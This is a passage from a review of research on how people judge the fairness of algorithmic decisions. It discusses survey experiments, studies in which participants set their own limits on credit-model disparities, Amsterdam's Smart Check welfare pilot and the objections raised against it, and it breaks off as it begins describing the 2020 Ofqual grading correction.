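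The sample was also small and unusual. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 dropped out, and the researchers removed another 109, mostly for signs of carelessness such as inconsistent answers to repeated questions. The remaining 85 had an average age of 30. The researchers had recruited through a university's computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. They also used a statistical test meant for separate groups of people, although the same 85 participants rated all three systems.

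The experiment varied the quantity of data, a technical explanation for a gap. Participants weren't told that employers had underpaid one group or that one group had borrowed more heavily, and they might well react differently to causes like these. The result supports the general idea that people care where a disparity comes from, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the lender's gap if it came from prejudice or from heavier borrowing.

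### Which information people think it fair to use

In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača's team studied what makes a feature, or piece of information, fair for an algorithm to use, and proposed eight properties that might matter. According to Starke and colleagues, the most important were relevance, reliability and whether the feature causes the outcome. People also tend to think it fairer to use features that a person can control. This view is close to luck egalitarianism, and it suggests that many people would let a lender consider reckless borrowing but would be less happy if it considered low pay.

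In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) then looked at who holds these opinions. They asked 329 Americans whether it was fair for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant. Respondents mostly approved of using the current charge and the number of prior offences. They were less sure about the defendant's juvenile crimes, and considered it unfair to use age, gender or race.

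Ratings varied with political views. Each step from very liberal toward very conservative on a five-point scale raised the average rating by 0.24 points out of seven, so the two ends were about one point apart. Liberals and conservatives ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, so they disagreed mainly about how fair it was to use such facts in general. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues relate this to research on how Americans explain crime and poverty, in which conservatives tend to stress individual responsibility and liberals the structure of society.

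Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records lower, by 0.8 points for felonies and 0.7 for misdemeanours. This is one of the few signs in the experimental literature that experience of a system changes how people judge it. But only about 48 respondents had attended a hearing, and people who attend hearings may differ from others in other ways. The researchers compared ten personal characteristics across eight facts, and chance alone would produce about four significant results in 80 comparisons at the usual 5% level. The two results for bail hearings meet a stricter 1% level. Two other results do not meet it. Men were slightly more accepting of the use of race, and white respondents were less accepting of the use of juvenile felonies.

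Age, gender and education had no clear effect. Albach and Wright had found much the same in a study of six kinds of decision, including bail, loans and insurance. They tested 4,536 possible relationships between demographics and ratings, and only 21 were significant.

People may change their minds about whether an algorithm should use sensitive information when they learn what effect it has. Nyarko and colleagues found in 2020 that respondents generally opposed including race or gender in a tool for assessing defendants before trial. Support rose substantially after the researchers explained that including this information could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. Perhaps respondents first relied on what using race usually means, and considered this particular use only after hearing the explanation.

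### The effect of a favourable result

Most participants in these studies had nothing to gain or lose. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave participants an apparent stake in the outcome. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and said that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its Master qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. After each worker submitted an identification number, the researchers said the algorithm had checked their record. In fact, no algorithm had checked the records. The researchers assigned passes and fails at random, and told everyone the truth at the end.

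Beforehand, workers saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. Half saw nearly equal rates of about 6% for every group, and the other half saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers also varied the description of how the algorithm was developed, for instance whether an outside firm had built it and whether the organisation published details of how it worked.

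The 579 workers in the analysis rated the algorithm on a seven-point scale. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points on average, and seeing the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. A worker's own result therefore affected the rating about two and a half times as much as a description of serious group bias. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.5, so the first effect is fairly large and the second is small.

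Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but workers who are good at the job and fail also have some reason to think that the algorithm makes mistakes. That can't be the full explanation, because workers who expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed, although the evidence is weaker for this group, which had only 153 members. Those who expected to fail and did gave the lowest ratings. Some may have expected to fail because they thought the system was biased against them. One wrote that being a woman over 54 "puts me at at least 2 disadvantages with this system."

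The way the ratings were put together complicates matters further.

Wang and colleagues averaged workers' responses to six statements. Four concerned fairness, but the other two were that the process would lead to great hiring decisions and that it would make mistakes. Some of the 1.03 points may therefore reflect doubts about the algorithm's competence.

The descriptions of how the algorithm was developed explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, but bias lowered workers' ratings more if an outside firm had built the algorithm or if the organisation published details about it. The published details might have led workers to expect better. People with more than a bachelor's degree barely changed their ratings when they failed, but there were only 70 of them.

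Explanations don't remove the effect of the outcome on fairness ratings. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment comparing five styles of explanation, in which the outcome influenced ratings more than the style did. In a study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, people rated an allocation as fairer when the explanation helped them see that it was equal, and as less fair when it helped them see that it was unequal. In Juijn and colleagues' hiring study, however, an explanation raised crowdworkers' ratings even when it revealed that gender was a main feature.

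Because a favourable result raises people's ratings of fairness, the hypothetical lender would probably get better ratings by surveying its customers than by surveying all its applicants. The lender could also raise its average rating by approving more people, without changing the gap between groups. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses feedback to assess fairness measure this effect and allow for it. An older meta-analysis by Skitka and colleagues, which they cite, suggests that this is possible, because it found that people's sense of having done well is distinct from their sense that the outcome was fair.

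### Human and algorithmic deciders

People might also judge the same decision differently depending on whether a human or an algorithm made it. Starke and colleagues found 14 studies that compared the two, with mixed results. In one, 54% of respondents thought AI would make fairer decisions and 33% thought a human would. Students in another study preferred an algorithm for university admissions. But in several studies of hiring and criminal justice, people thought human decisions were fairer, mainly because they believed algorithms ignore context and anything that is hard to put into numbers.

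The type of task explains some of the disagreement. In a 2018 study, Lee found that people considered humans and algorithms equally fair at mechanical tasks, such as assigning work, but considered humans fairer at tasks that seem to need human skill, such as evaluating work. Nagtegaal found that people preferred algorithms for simple decisions and humans for complex ones. The importance of a decision may have the opposite effect, since Araujo and colleagues reported that people thought algorithms fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice.

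Judgements of fairness also depend on which human the algorithm would replace. In an American experiment on policing, Miller and Keiser found that black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones only when too few of the human officers were black. An average preference for human deciders could therefore hide a sizeable group of people who have good reason to distrust the humans who would decide their cases.

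A 2018 study found that respondents were more willing to accept a discriminatory outcome from an algorithm than from a person. The disparity was the same in both cases, so the extra acceptance must have come from how people think about machines. They may assume that an algorithm has no prejudice or that nobody chose the result, but the lender's approval figures don't support either assumption.

In some studies, people judge algorithmic decision-making to be fairer when a human is involved. Nagtegaal's participants thought combining a human and an algorithm was the fairest way to make complex decisions. Participants in a study by Newman and colleagues thought human oversight made an algorithm fairer, but they still preferred a decision by humans alone. Wang and colleagues told some workers that staff would review the algorithm's decisions case by case, but this made no significant difference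 to the workers' fairness judgements.

### Judgement and conduct

Someone can sincerely believe that race should not affect a bail decision and still treat black and white defendants differently. Ratings cannot reveal this, so researchers have to watch people make decisions.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a parole experiment with 48 Americans, with equal numbers of black and white participants and of men and women. Each participant read profiles of parole candidates, with photographs, and decided whether to release them. The researchers took the profiles from the COMPAS data and changed them so that criminal histories no longer differed by race or sex.

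Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI system, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was, and against whom. The order varied. No real AI produced the recommendations, which were balanced so that following them would not favour either group.

The researchers calculated how much each participant's rate of refusing parole differed between black and white candidates. The average difference was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 19 with recommendations and 14 with the chart as well. The gap between men and women also shrank, from 23 points to 19 and then 12. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer.

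One problem with this conclusion is that the calculation ignores the direction of each difference, so participants who are harder on black candidates don't cancel out those who are harder on white ones. As a result, random variation counts as bias, and there is more of it when people make fewer decisions. Participants who tossed a coin for every candidate would have an average racial gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. These are almost exactly the gaps in the experiment.

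Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. But the racial gaps are so close to what coin-tossing would produce that they are weak evidence that anyone's behavior changed. Giving every condition the same number of decisions would show whether it did. The charts were also hard to read. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they rated the system with charts as the least usable of the three.

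Other researchers have asked people what they would do about a system they considered unfair. Students who thought an admissions algorithm was fair were less inclined to protest against it, and those who thought its procedure was fair were less likely to say they would leave the university. Job applicants who felt an algorithmic process had treated them badly were more likely to say they would sue. These are stated intentions, which people may not act on.

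### Samples, stakes and scales

*Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the review, covers 58 studies. They use a wide variety of concepts and measurements, and their evidence comes almost entirely from Western democracies. This variety makes it hard to tell whether studies such as the experiments above have different results because people judge fairness differently or because the researchers asked different questions.

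| Study | People analysed | What they had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 per scenario | Which of two algorithms is more discriminatory |
| Wang and colleagues | 579 | How far they agree with six statements about a process |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | 329 | Whether it is fair to use a piece of information |
| Sasaki and colleagues | 1,533 | Which metric suits a scenario best |
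| Tong and colleagues | 85 | How fair a system is |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 | Whether to grant parole |

A person could give consistent answers to all six and still seem to hold conflicting views. For example, they might call an algorithm discriminatory because it refuses parole to more black defendants, but think it fair to use prior offences, even though these produce much of the difference.

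Of the 39 studies in the earlier version of the review, seven measured perceived fairness with a single question, and 16 adapted scales from research on human decisions. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale that covers the different aspects of algorithmic fairness. Scores from different researchers' scales therefore can't be compared directly.

A more basic problem is that people may not understand the metrics they are asked to judge. Saha and colleagues tested non-experts' understanding of fairness metrics and found that equalized odds was particularly hard for them. They also found that people who understood the definition they were shown were more likely to reject it. If this holds generally, a survey that doesn't test comprehension will overstate how many people support a metric.

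The four-country survey tested whether respondents understood the metrics, and 62% failed. In France, only 241 of 1,000 passed. The pass mark was four correct answers out of eight, which someone guessing at four-option questions would reach about 11% of the time. If everyone either understood the metrics or guessed, roughly 100 of the 241 French respondents who passed would have been guessing. Their apparent enthusiasm for quantitative parity, the first metric on the list, is therefore somewhat suspect.

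Most of the samples are also convenience samples. Of the crowdworkers Srivastava and colleagues recruited, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of Americans. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues made an effort to recruit conservatives, but 60% of their respondents had a bachelor's degree, about twice the national share. Since political views affect these ratings, an average from such a sample probably understates how much Americans accept.

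van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 200 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and FAccT. Most participants lived in the United States, as did most of the researchers. The studies also tended to question people only once. This matters for a system like the lender's, because an applicant may feel differently about a refusal after a second one, or after a friend with a similar income gets a loan.

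Participants may also try to please the researcher. van Berkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's preference for a technology was two and a half times as strong when they believed the interviewer had developed it. The effect was twice as large when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. A researcher who asks whether an algorithm discriminates by race could easily influence participants in a similar way.

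Research on attitudes to AI in general has similar gaps. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications, few of which dealt mainly with fairness. Nearly 60% of the publications relied on surveys and only 12% on survey experiments. About 28% were about the United States, and only one in ten compared countries. Surveys without an experiment can show that people in one country worry more than people in another, but they are less able to show what would make either group worry less.

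Rasel and colleagues designed their questionnaire partly to address the Western bias. It is for university students in Bangladesh, is available in two languages, and uses situations they probably know from their own phones, such as ride-sharing prices, beauty filters and targeted advertising. This familiarity should make the answers less hypothetical. However, students are still a convenience sample, and a beauty filter that works badly on dark skin is a different kind of harm from a refused loan.

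Participants in nearly all of this research had nothing real at stake. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have answered differently if the algorithm could have made decisions about them. The experiment with the fake qualification shows how large the difference could be, but the researchers had to deceive participants to make the stakes seem real. Researchers could hardly study parole or medical algorithms the same way, by falsely telling people that they had lost their parole or had cancer.

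The experiments also provide little evidence about how the size of a disparity affects people's judgement. In Tong and colleagues' survey, the separate models differed by about ten points whenever they differed at all, so the ratings don't show whether participants would have accepted a gap of 20 points. Wang and colleagues compared one very unequal set of error rates with one nearly equal set. They warn that bias might have mattered more or less, compared with passing or failing, if it had been larger or smaller.

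## Studies that ask affected people to set the limit

The most direct way to learn how large a disparity people accept is to ask them for a number. Few researchers have tried, partly because participants must understand a metric before they can set a limit on it. Those who have usually explain the metrics on a screen, let participants explore a model's decisions, and ask them to think aloud while they choose.

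### Asking which disparities matter

In an early version of this approach, researchers asked people which metrics a model should satisfy, but not how closely. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers about software that estimates the risk that a child is being maltreated. Call workers at child abuse hotlines use such estimates when deciding which reports to follow up. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has had such a tool since 2016.

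Participants considered five attributes, including the family's race and whether it received public assistance. For each, they said whether the model should ignore it, flag every group at the same rate, or make errors at the same rates in every group. They slightly preferred equal error rates (equalized odds). They also judged whether pairs of cases should get the same prediction, and in most scenarios they agreed very little with one another.

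The interviewers didn't ask whether a parent who wants equal error rates across races would consider a difference of two percentage points close enough. Also, only the parents are affected people in the strict sense, since social workers are more likely to use such a system than to be its subject.

### EARN Fairness

In *EARN Fairness* (short for Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate), Lin Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people with no background in AI for limits as well as metrics. The participants, aged 18 to 47, saw a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The model was trained on the German Credit dataset and classified 76% of 200 test applicants correctly.

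Each participant spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive program that explained eight metrics. Six compare groups, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and conditional statistical parity. The other two concern individuals. Counterfactual fairness, in the simple version used here, is the share of applicants whose rating stays the same when the program changes only a protected attribute. Consistency measures how closely each applicant's rating matches those of the five most similar applicants.

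Participants ranked their three favourite metrics and set three limits. The first was for gaps between groups, such as women and men, and the second was for gaps between subgroups, such as younger women and older men. The third was for individual fairness, where, unlike with gaps, a higher percentage is fairer and 100% is perfect.

| Limit | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | People who demanded perfection |
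|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 9.28% | 7.51 | 0% to 30% | 2 |
| Gap between subgroups | 13.00% | 9.96 | 0% to 32% | 2 |
| Individual fairness | 92.44% | 8.53 | 70% to 100% | 4 |

The means hide a lot of disagreement. One participant accepted gaps of 30% and an individual score of 70%, while another accepted no departure from perfection on any of the three. (Lin Luo and colleagues write that no two participants set the same three limits, but their table shows two people who both chose 10%, 20% and 95%.)

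Nine of the 18 participants set a group limit of 10% or more and would accept the hypothetical lender's 9-point gap in approvals. The other nine set a limit of 8% or less and would reject it. All 18, including the two who demanded perfection, would accept the lender if they measured its fairness by equalized odds, because it has no gap on that measure.

Ten participants said they left some room for unfairness, mostly because they thought perfection was impossible in practice. Five gave reasons for wanting perfect fairness on at least one of the limits. Only one mentioned a trade-off with accuracy, and only one mentioned the law.

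Seven people allowed larger gaps between subgroups than between groups, and only one did the opposite. One participant said that considering more factors called for "more leeway". There is a statistical argument for allowing larger gaps, since the program reports the largest gap between any two subgroups, and small subgroups can differ a great deal by chance. The choice is harder to defend morally, because a young woman might well ask why she should accept a larger gap than women in general.

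The program may also have influenced the limits. Participants set them with a slider, and each metric's dot turned green if the model passed and red if it failed. Someone who already thought the model was fair could move the slider until the dots turned green.

### What the teams agreed on

The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people with different preferences, and asked each team to agree on a metric. One person didn't attend.

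The first team relied on majority votes until it split evenly between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It decided to apply conditional statistical parity across subgroups first, and to check counterfactual fairness if an applicant complained. In the second team, everyone presented their favourite metrics, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It eventually combined conditional statistical parity with both individual metrics. Two members dominated the third team's debate, and the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

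All three teams therefore reached agreement by combining metrics. This let most people keep something they wanted, and it had no downside for them because they didn't have to build a model that satisfied all the combined metrics. Lin Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics may conflict in practice.

The teams did not negotiate limits, which would probably have been harder. The second team included the person who accepted a 30% gap between groups and another who accepted none, and it could not have settled that difference by adopting both numbers.

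### A limit for every attribute

In *I think this is fair* (2026), Lin Luo and colleagues asked for much more detailed limits. They recruited 30 people without AI expertise, and each spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a new version of the program. It used the same credit dataset, which describes applicants by 20 attributes.

Participants first chose and ranked the attributes they considered crucial for assessing fairness. Next, they matched attributes with metrics, or invented their own, and set a limit for each pair. Finally, the researcher told them that metrics can conflict and invited them to change their ranking.

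To set the limit, the researcher asked participants, "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" They could answer anything from 0% to 100%. The researcher explained that 0% meant expecting a perfectly fair result, and that a system that exceeded a participant's limit would be unfair by that participant's own standard.

The analysis covers 26 people and 128 attribute-metric pairs. The researchers left out the other four participants because those four cared about whether the model used the right information to judge who could afford a loan, rather than about its results for different groups. One of them said that a bank's main objective isn't only a matter of morality. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of outcome metrics, but it removes people who might have accepted large gaps. Hanna, who accepts the lender's gap because its decisions follow repayment, might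 have been left out too.

The 26 chose about six attributes each, and between them they chose every attribute except the size of the loan. Gender and being a foreign worker came up most often, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. Only gender and age are protected by law, although being a foreign worker can be a clue to race. Many participants also picked attributes that a standard audit would ignore:

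- whether the applicant had registered a telephone (15 people)
- how many dependants the applicant had (12 people)
- what the loan was for (10 people)

One participant called the telephone question "just nonsense". Others thought a bank shouldn't judge people's reasons for borrowing. Their concern seems to be that a bank could refuse someone a loan because of irrelevant information, whether or not that information is connected with a disadvantaged group. This concern is closer to Piotr's complaint about the error in his file than to a complaint about discrimination.

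Twenty of the 26 people also chose different metrics for different attributes. They used a custom metric for 28 of the 128 pairs, usually a combination of existing ones. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular choice, with 31 pairs.

Lin Luo and colleagues report mean limits for some of the most common pairs:

| Attribute | Metric | Mean limit | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | 6.00% | 5 |
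| Telephone | Counterfactual fairness | 4.75% | 6 |
| Dependants | Conditional statistical parity | 3.50% | 3 |
| Foreign worker | Equalized odds | 3.20% | 5 |

The figure for foreign workers is the average of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 5%. Another participant accepted 40% for foreign workers but had chosen equal opportunity as the metric. If that person had chosen equalized odds and kept the same limit, the average would have been 9.3%.

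### Were participants stricter than law and practice?

Lin Luo and colleagues conclude that their participants were usually stricter than "the legal benchmark of 20% deviation" and a common development standard of about 10%. *EARN Fairness* makes a similar claim about its averages. If this were true, developers who met the usual standards would still disappoint the people their systems affect.

The main problem is that these percentages measure different things. The legal benchmark, the four-fifths rule, concerns the ratio of two selection rates, while most of the participants' limits concern either a difference in rates or a share of changed decisions.

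In the study's test data, the model rates 124 of 145 men (86%) and 46 of 55 women (84%) as good credit. With the men's rate at 86%, the four-fifths rule would allow a gap of about 17 percentage points. But if a lender approved only 10% of men, the rule would allow a gap of two points, so a participant who set a limit of five points would be more lenient than the rule.

Counterfactual fairness is even harder to compare. A 6% limit for age means that changing applicants' ages may alter at most 12 of the 200 decisions. If a model doesn't use age, changing ages would alter none, so the model would satisfy the strictest participant even if it approved far fewer young people than old ones. Lin Luo and colleagues say that limits on different metrics may not be comparable, and suggest converting all metrics to a common scale from 0 to 1. Even on that scale, a changed decision and a gap in approval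 rates would still be different kinds of unfairness.

The legal benchmark is also the wrong one, because it comes from US guidelines on hiring. These participants were in Glasgow and were judging credit, where the Equality Act's proportionality test applies.

The 10% standard also has a weak basis. Both studies cite *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic Data* (Gupta, Bhatt and Pandey, 2021), a short paper by three Mastercard researchers on whether artificial training data makes models more biased. The researchers treat a model as fair if the difference between groups is below 0.1, and attribute this cut-off to "the literature" without naming a source. They also accept ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. One of their models predicts a high income for 27% of men and 9% of women, a ratio of about 0.33, but they report 0.80. They seem to have compared the shares predicted to have a low income, which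 are 73% and 91%.

Even setting these problems aside, the raw percentages only weakly support the claim. The mean group limit in *EARN Fairness* is just below 10%, but with 18 people and so much variation, the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points either way, and that assumes a random sample. The mean subgroup limit is 13%, which is more lenient than the 10% standard.

In the later study, at least 33 of the 128 limits were 10% or higher, and they came from at least 11 of the 26 participants. One person set a limit of 20% for all eight of their attributes. The low averages in the table above cover only 19 of the 128 limits.

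The wording of the question could also have lowered the answers. People had to say how much "unfairness" they would accept, and few people like to tell a researcher that they are comfortable with unfairness. The wording also treats any departure from the metric's ideal as unfair. Hanna could answer 0% and still accept the lender's 9-point gap, because she doesn't think the gap is unfair. She might give a much higher number if asked how many points of difference in approval rates she would accept.

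A low limit can also be impossible to check when groups are small. Among test applicants who were unemployed or had been in their job for less than a year, the model approved 17 of 23 men and 16 of 20 women. The gap is six percentage points in the women's favour, so a participant who chose conditional statistical parity with a 5% limit would have to call the model unfair to these men. Approving one more man would have reduced the gap to less than two points.

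Many of these participants chose low numbers, and some had thought carefully about why. But the two studies don't show that people affected by credit decisions are stricter than the law or developers.

### The disagreement over demographic parity

None of the 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* made demographic parity their first choice, though two put it third. In the 2026 study, nobody chose it for any of the 128 pairs. But it matched most participants' choices in the 2019 experiment by Srivastava and colleagues.

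The options participants were given probably explain much of this difference. Participants in the 2019 experiment knew nothing about the jobs or savings of the ten invented people they saw, so they couldn't compare people in similar circumstances. Conditional statistical parity, the most popular first choice in *EARN Fairness*, requires demographic parity among people who have, for example, the same kind of job. Without that information, someone who favours it might pick the same algorithms as a supporter of demographic parity.

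The tasks also differed. The 2019 participants could pick the more discriminatory algorithm just by noticing who got the bad predictions. The credit studies asked people to choose a rule for assessing a system, which may make them think harder about exceptions, such as an applicant who can't repay.

Participants in the credit studies also received far more explanation. The 2026 program described the strengths and limitations of each metric, drawing partly on comments from earlier lay participants. These descriptions could have helped people see that demographic parity ignores who would repay, but they could also have passed on the earlier participants' preferences. Explanation can't account for the whole difference, however, because demographic parity still did well in the crime scenario when Srivastava and colleagues displayed the value of every metric.

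The results of the credit studies may also be specific to loans. Many people think that a bank should lend to those who can repay, and 16 of the 26 participants in the 2026 study objected to the use of certain attributes as irrelevant to repayment. People may be less willing to let a defendant's circumstances justify a difference in predictions of future crime.

The samples had little in common either. The 2019 participants were crowdworkers, most of them liberal. The 26 people in Glasgow included seven from China, seven from India and three from Britain, and all but one had a university degree.

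An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same people both tasks and showing half of them the jobs and savings of the ten invented people. If demographic parity lost its lead only in that half, the original result would reflect missing information more than a belief in equal rates. Until someone runs it, a developer shouldn't cite either result as what the public wants.

### Answers without consequences

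Small studies like these are good for finding concerns that researchers hadn't thought of. A single participant can point out that a missing telephone number could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, and if 15 people choose that attribute, the lender has good reason to look into it. The studies also show that people without AI training can choose a metric and give sensible reasons for it, at least with help. But estimating how many people would accept a 9-point gap would require a much larger and more representative sample.

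A researcher sat with every participant, ready to answer questions about the task or the program. In the 2026 study, nine people said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. Lin Luo and colleagues judged from participants' spoken reasoning that everyone had understood the metrics correctly, but they report no separate comprehension test. An online survey without a researcher present might get quite different answers.

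The participants also set their limits without having to give anything up. Nobody told them that a lower limit might mean more defaults or higher interest rates, so a limit of 1% appeared to have no more drawbacks than one of 10%. They learned that metrics can conflict only after they had chosen their numbers. In the final task, when they could reorder their priorities, ten of the 26 did so, which suggests that their views were still developing.

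No participant had a loan at stake. The researchers did not tell participants whether the model would rate them as good or bad credit, because people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them. This avoided one source of bias, but it meant that the people setting the limit were only potentially affected by such decisions. Fifteen of the 26 participants had never applied for a loan. Lin Luo and colleagues report that participants tolerated less unfairness when they saw the harm as greater, so people who had been refused a loan might have set lower limits.

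## How affected people judged systems in use

People who apply for welfare benefits in Amsterdam have more to lose than volunteers who judge a lender they will never use. Officials who doubt an application can demand the applicant's bank records, summon them to city hall or turn up at their home, and the money may come late. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which applications to investigate. It tested the model for bias, consulted a council representing benefit recipients, and later gave journalists several versions of the model. Few other systems allow such a close comparison between the disparities officials measured and the objections people raised.

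### What Smart Check decided

Before Smart Check, caseworkers screened welfare applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), produced by MIT Technology Review with two other newsrooms. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city's main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

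The model used 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Staff still checked each flagged application, and another employee made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register.

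Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the joint investigation, adds that the city admitted the label was open to subjective interpretation.

### Choosing a metric and closing a gap

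The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other metrics for the first version of the model. In the table, "honest" means that the application did not warrant an investigation.

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
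| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Flagged, as a share of honest applicants | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Honest, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three metrics, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The choice between the second and third metrics matters a lot to an honest applicant. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were honest. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure on its chosen metric to 13.70%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, versus 26% for an honest Dutch applicant.

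In May 2022 the city tested this version on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

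The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among cases that did not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between errors and non-Western nationality, or anything correlated with it. On the city's metric, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. But the gap between men and women remained, honest full-time parents became even more likely than other honest applicants to be flagged, and the share of flags that were wrong differed more between nationalities than before.

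### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted Smart Check model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed scrutiny, although it had been 20% more accurate in internal tests. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, both the reverse of what the first test had found.

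Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 18% of the women and 14.75% of the men, the gap would be 3.25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points.

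Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult for him to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

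### The council that wanted it stopped

Amsterdam's Participation Council had 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates for them. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the city dropped some variables, including age, but the members still opposed the system. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

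The council wrote the letter two months before the city first tested the model for bias, so it cannot have been reacting to a measured disparity. Still, Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" for their opposition. The council also objected that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and no bias test could answer that objection. In a batch of 1,000 applications, the model would assess about 970 people who had committed no fraud to find about 30 who had.

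The city had the reasonable reply that caseworkers already screened every application and looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud. This would not have satisfied van der Vliet, who said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with its distrust of recipients and with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living.

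De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal. Their fear had some basis. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles in its childcare benefits system, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of fraud. It resigned over the affair in 2021. People who remember this have evidence about how officials may use a risk score, and a bias test on the score does not examine that use.

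Henk Kroon, who advises benefit recipients, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that errors would be harder to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off even if migrants as a whole were not. He also doubted that a city should be allowed to judge people's future behaviour from past data at all. The trade union federation FNV (2021) had already argued, in a letter about risk profiling in general, that prejudiced treatment is unacceptable even if nobody wrongly loses a benefit.

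The city went ahead with the pilot despite the council's letter. In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, the elected city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city's official notice, attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A city web page, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, presents Smart Check as an example of involving citizens. It credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but omits that the council wanted the project stopped.

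### Grading students without exams

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, including A-levels, which students in England take at 18 and universities use for admissions. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. The estimates would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Some schools estimated more generously than others, so Ofqual thought a common correction was necessary for fairness.

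Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) illustrates the correction with a school that has 35 students in a subject. For grade B or better, it works like this:

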